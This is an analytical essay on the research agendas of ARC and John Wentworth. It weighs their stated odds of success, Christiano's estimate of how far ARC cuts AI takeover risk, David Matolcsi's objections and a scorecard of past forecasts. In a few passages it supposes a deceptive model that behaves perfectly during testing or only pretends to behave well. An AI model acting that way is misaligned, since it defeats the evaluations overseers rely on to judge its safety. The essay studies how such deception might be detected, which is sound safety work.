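ARC's 2026 research overview, in which the researcher Mike Winer speaks only for himself, gives an example of the reasoning ARC wants to automate. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. They check 1,000 numbers at random and find that 540 do (an invented count). Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 54 percent. The kind of estimate ARC wants starts from a reason to expect half and treats each result as evidence about that number alone. The estimate barely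 moves from 50 percent, because about a billion numbers remain unchecked.

Winer calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it doesn't depend on assuming that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. The distinction matters for safety because a deceptive model might behave perfectly in every test. Someone who extrapolates from the tests will conclude that the model is safe, while an estimate built from its weights might show how often it would do something catastrophic.

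Winer lists five ingredients that the full plan needs:

| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimates from a network's weights instead of its test results | An algorithm beats sampling on average for a simple type of network with random weights |
| Detecting the structure that training adds, and using it to improve the estimates | Half-formed ideas, and no nontrivial example that ARC fully understands |
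| Handling real-world inputs | Very little concrete work, but the problem now consists of definite technical questions |
| A definition of the behavior to aim for | The most neglected part, with any tests years away |
| Detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has stated a well-defined conjecture |

The second row is the most important gap, because the structure that training adds makes a network useful or dangerous. Winer says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag. ARC is seeking outside help with the first ingredient through a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

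### Rebuilding the arithmetic

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2 percent of the risk. He doesn't show how he gets from the 10 percent to the 2 percent, but the main part of the calculation must have this form:

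share of risk removed = chance of success × share of risk that success removes × ARC's share of the credit.

ARC's share of the credit is the part of the chance of success that would disappear if ARC did not do the work now. If the chance of success is 10 percent and the result is 2 percent, the other two factors multiply to 0.2. Christiano also counts some smaller benefits toward the 2 percent, so success removes at most about a fifth of the risk after adjusting for ARC's share of the credit.

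A fifth is compatible with Christiano's statement that success would cut the risk by a lot. The product would be a fifth if success removed half of the risk and ARC deserved 40 percent of the credit, or if success removed 80 percent of the risk and ARC deserved a quarter of the credit. The first combination is easier to reconcile with his worry about badly applied methods. If half of the takeover risk came from that source and a new theory did nothing about it, success could remove at most the other half.

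Halving or doubling the chance of success has a simple effect if the product stays at a fifth:

| ARC's chance of success | Share of risk removed | Takeover risk falls from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 2% | 19.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 19.2% |

If a funder could spend the same money on something else that cuts the risk by 0.1 points, ARC would be the better choice in every row, but it would be the worse choice in every row if the alternative cut the risk by a full point. The funder needs to examine the 10 percent estimate only if the alternative would cut the risk by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. If it would cut the risk by 0.3 points, for example, ARC's break-even probability is 0.3 / (20 × 0.2), or 7.5 percent.

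Even 0.4 points is a large effect to expect from a small organization. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, though he expects it to grow quickly. He adds that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some of the gambles would succeed and greatly reduce the risk. Halving the risk would take about 34 such projects if each removed 2 percent of the risk left by the others.

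His 10 percent also depends on a guess about the deadline. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on November 16, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. If ARC has no chance of finishing within a year, an overall chance of 10 percent implies a 15 percent chance when it has longer. But if 10 percent is the chance when it has longer, the overall chance is only 6.7 percent. Christiano's forecasts are consistent with either reading. Two months earlier, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years.

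The odds on the two bets offer another check on the 10 percent estimate. Suppose "very likely" means 90 percent and "less than even" means 40 percent. Both bets would then succeed 36 percent of the time, and ARC would need a 28 percent chance of finishing before the deadline when they do to reach 10 percent overall. A critic can accept Christiano's view of mathematics and still think 28 percent is too high for a team that doesn't yet understand one nontrivial example of the structure it needs to find.

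### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because he no longer believed in the plan. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) explains why. He puts the chance that the ambitious plan works at about zero, while ARC's researchers, as he understands it, usually say 10 to 20 percent.

Some of his doubts concern the first bet. Mathematicians often have informal arguments for statements they can't prove, but nobody has a formal language for such arguments, and creating one would revolutionize mathematics. ARC's researchers looked for an informal argument for the Hadamard conjecture, that certain grids of plus and minus ones exist in every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but the team found no simple reason why it should be. Matolcsi thought this was awkward for an agenda that assumes such a reason exists.

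He worries most about facts that a network picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing else inside the network explains it. ARC has to accept some such facts without further explanation. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked" this way, it would learn nothing about whether the good behavior is a pretense.

A search for explanations might also waste effort. A model could have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A program that scores explanations by how much they unify might use all its time rediscovering Newton's laws and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety.

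Another ARC researcher at first hoped to set aside the question of brute facts, then conceded that no realistic application could avoid it, because any model with serious alignment problems will have learned from real data. Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent, and to take only facts about the outside world as given. ARC should be able to calculate more accurately than someone who plays out many games how much losing a queen hurts the program's chances. Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide in advance which facts to explain, because one explanation would describe all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator would work through the unimportant details by brute computation.

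Christiano grants that these changes make the agenda look much more ambitious. They answer the question about brute facts more clearly, but they replace a conceptual gap with a promise of results that ARC doesn't yet have. Matolcsi had said it would give him hope if one method could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and ARC's success with random networks doesn't meet that standard.

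Matolcsi's zero and Christiano's 10 percent are both personal judgments. Matolcsi says that if he raised his figure just to avoid being overconfident, the enormous stakes would oblige him to work at ARC. That explains why he would not want to raise it, but it isn't evidence that the odds are low. His specific objections are more useful to a funder than his odds, because the funder can check whether ARC has answered them.

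### ARC's forecast from 2022

ARC has made predictions about this line of work before. In 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps:

1. Define "explanation" formally.
2. Find specific enough explanations for important behaviors.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behavior happens because of a particular explanation.

ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months, by mid-2023 at the latest. It saw no simple reason why the second step should be feasible and called it the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

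The third step has gone badly. It is now the optional last ingredient in Winer's list, and he says work on it is mostly on hold. He can't begin to describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. There may have been some progress in early 2023, but by 2026 nobody had stated a precise conjecture.

The first step is harder to score because ARC didn't define "significant". According to Matolcsi, ARC had set aside the general formal language for explanations by 2025. Its newer estimation methods are real progress on a related problem, but they appeared about two years after the forecast expired. Someone who first interned at ARC in 2022 wrote on ARC's blog that conceptual and theoretical progress was faster in 2025 than at any other time since that internship, which would mean it was slower during the six months the forecast covered.

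ARC's warning about the second step looks sound. Of the ingredients ARC considers essential, finding structure in trained networks is still the one for which it has the least to show. But ARC set no date for that step, so it can't be judged late.

### Wentworth's plan and its updates

Wentworth instead asks which features of the world any capable learner will end up using as concepts. He calls these features natural abstractions. A gas contains a vast number of colliding molecules, but after a short time its energy, volume and number of particles are all that anyone can use to predict its behavior. A person, an AI and an alien would therefore all have reason to use those three quantities. If AI systems share human concepts in this way, researchers might be able to find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts and direct the AI toward it.

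Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time and put his median date for AGI 10 to 15 years away. He later disclosed that those odds rested on a private estimate that the work would take about eight years, roughly three for the core concepts and five for turning theory into practice. That would fit comfortably before his median date for AGI, and he then lowered his confidence to allow for bad surprises.

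Much of his optimism depended on the field as a whole. He predicted that alignment would stop being preparadigmatic within about five years (by roughly the end of 2026), and that he would at least have a workable paradigm of his own. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

Wentworth's *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) reports that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He still judged overall progress to be in line with the eight-year estimate or slightly ahead, because the theory was moving faster than he had expected. He noted that fast theory and slow practice can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but the gap seemed too small to worry about yet. He gave a 40 percent chance that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years.

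The main advance he reports in *The Plan* (2023) is the mathematics of natural latents. A natural latent, such as a gas's temperature, is a summary that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system and that accounts for what those parts have in common. Unlike his earlier theory, this mathematics still works when those two conditions hold only approximately.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor based on the theory. The editor did not work very well, and they called the project a major mistake mainly because they learned so little from it. At the end of 2024, having largely lost hope for a paradigm, Wentworth wrote that his odds of a good outcome were now definitely below 50 percent. He and Lorell thought they needed to become three to four times as productive to be on track.

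*The Plan* (2025) contains no new odds. Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as "wide open". On the private schedule from 2021, the core concepts should have been largely finished about a year earlier. One commenter wrote that progress did not seem to match Wentworth's stated beliefs about how close he was, and suspected he was looking for a general theory after studying too few examples.

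### Which forecasts anyone can score

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: efficient algorithms for abstraction | Mid-2022 | Missed |
| ARC: significant progress on defining explanations | Mid-2023 | Unclear, because "significant" has no definition |
| ARC: significant progress on tracing a behavior to its explanation | Mid-2023 | Little to show by 2026 |
| Wentworth: 40% chance that the field converges on decoding networks | End of 2024 | Did not happen |
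| Wentworth: a paradigm for the field, or at least for himself | About the end of 2026 | No sign of one for the field; his own is a matter of opinion |
| Wentworth: better than even odds of working before AGI | When AGI arrives | Not yet known, but he has lowered the odds |
| Christiano: significant chance of discovering failure within 6 to 12 months | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Christiano: 10% chance of ARC's most ambitious goals | Before broadly superhuman AI | Not yet known |

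Both agendas moved more slowly than the people pursuing them expected, so a funder should lengthen similar schedules. But this record contains few clear results, and the forecasts from each agenda are not independent. The failed 40 percent forecast is especially weak evidence against Wentworth's judgment, since he had put failure at 60 percent. It favors a forecaster who had said 10 percent over him by a factor of only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6).

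We won't learn much about the accuracy of these odds from the final outcomes either. If ARC fails, that will be almost as consistent with a 20 percent chance of success as with Christiano's 10 percent. The smaller forecasts with dates are a better test, and both agendas fell behind on them.

### A number from someone with a stake

Christiano's and Wentworth's odds are easier to criticize than a claim that their work is "promising". Matolcsi could respond to the estimate of 10 to 20 percent with an estimate of zero and give reasons, and readers could see Wentworth's confidence fall between 2021 and 2024. But neither man derived his main figure from data. Each figure is the judgment of someone who has committed years of work to the agenda.

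Christiano is also recruiting for ARC, but he passed up many other options to take the job, which suggests he believes his estimate. His belief doesn't make the estimate accurate, and the optimizer's curse also applies to people choosing their own work.

Staff turnover adds to the problem. Matolcsi, who left ARC to do something else, thinks his former colleagues would do the same if they shared his pessimism. A survey of current staff would therefore miss many of the people who think ARC's work will fail, and a survey of those who left would have the opposite bias. Outsiders have less at stake but also know less about the work. Christiano believes the safety community undervalues work like ARC's, which could explain why the theory of deep learning ranked 68th in the IAPS survey. The experts surveyed could equally have ranked it low because they had noticed the obstacles Matolcsi describes.

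A funder could get more from Christiano's numbers by also asking him how much of the risk success would remove, how much of the credit belongs to ARC, and what he would accept as failure. An agreed sign of failure would turn his 6 to 12 months into a proper stopping rule. Suppose a doomed agenda has a 50 percent chance of visibly failing within a year, and a sound one has no chance of appearing to fail. If the year passed without bad news, the estimate of ARC's chance of success should rise from 10 to 18 percent. If only 20 percent of doomed agendas would visibly fail that quickly, it should rise to just 12 percent. Without an agreed sign of failure, the person who runs ARC decides whether there has been bad news. Matolcsi's test, finding a single method that explains several trained networks, would be a good starting point for agreeing on one.
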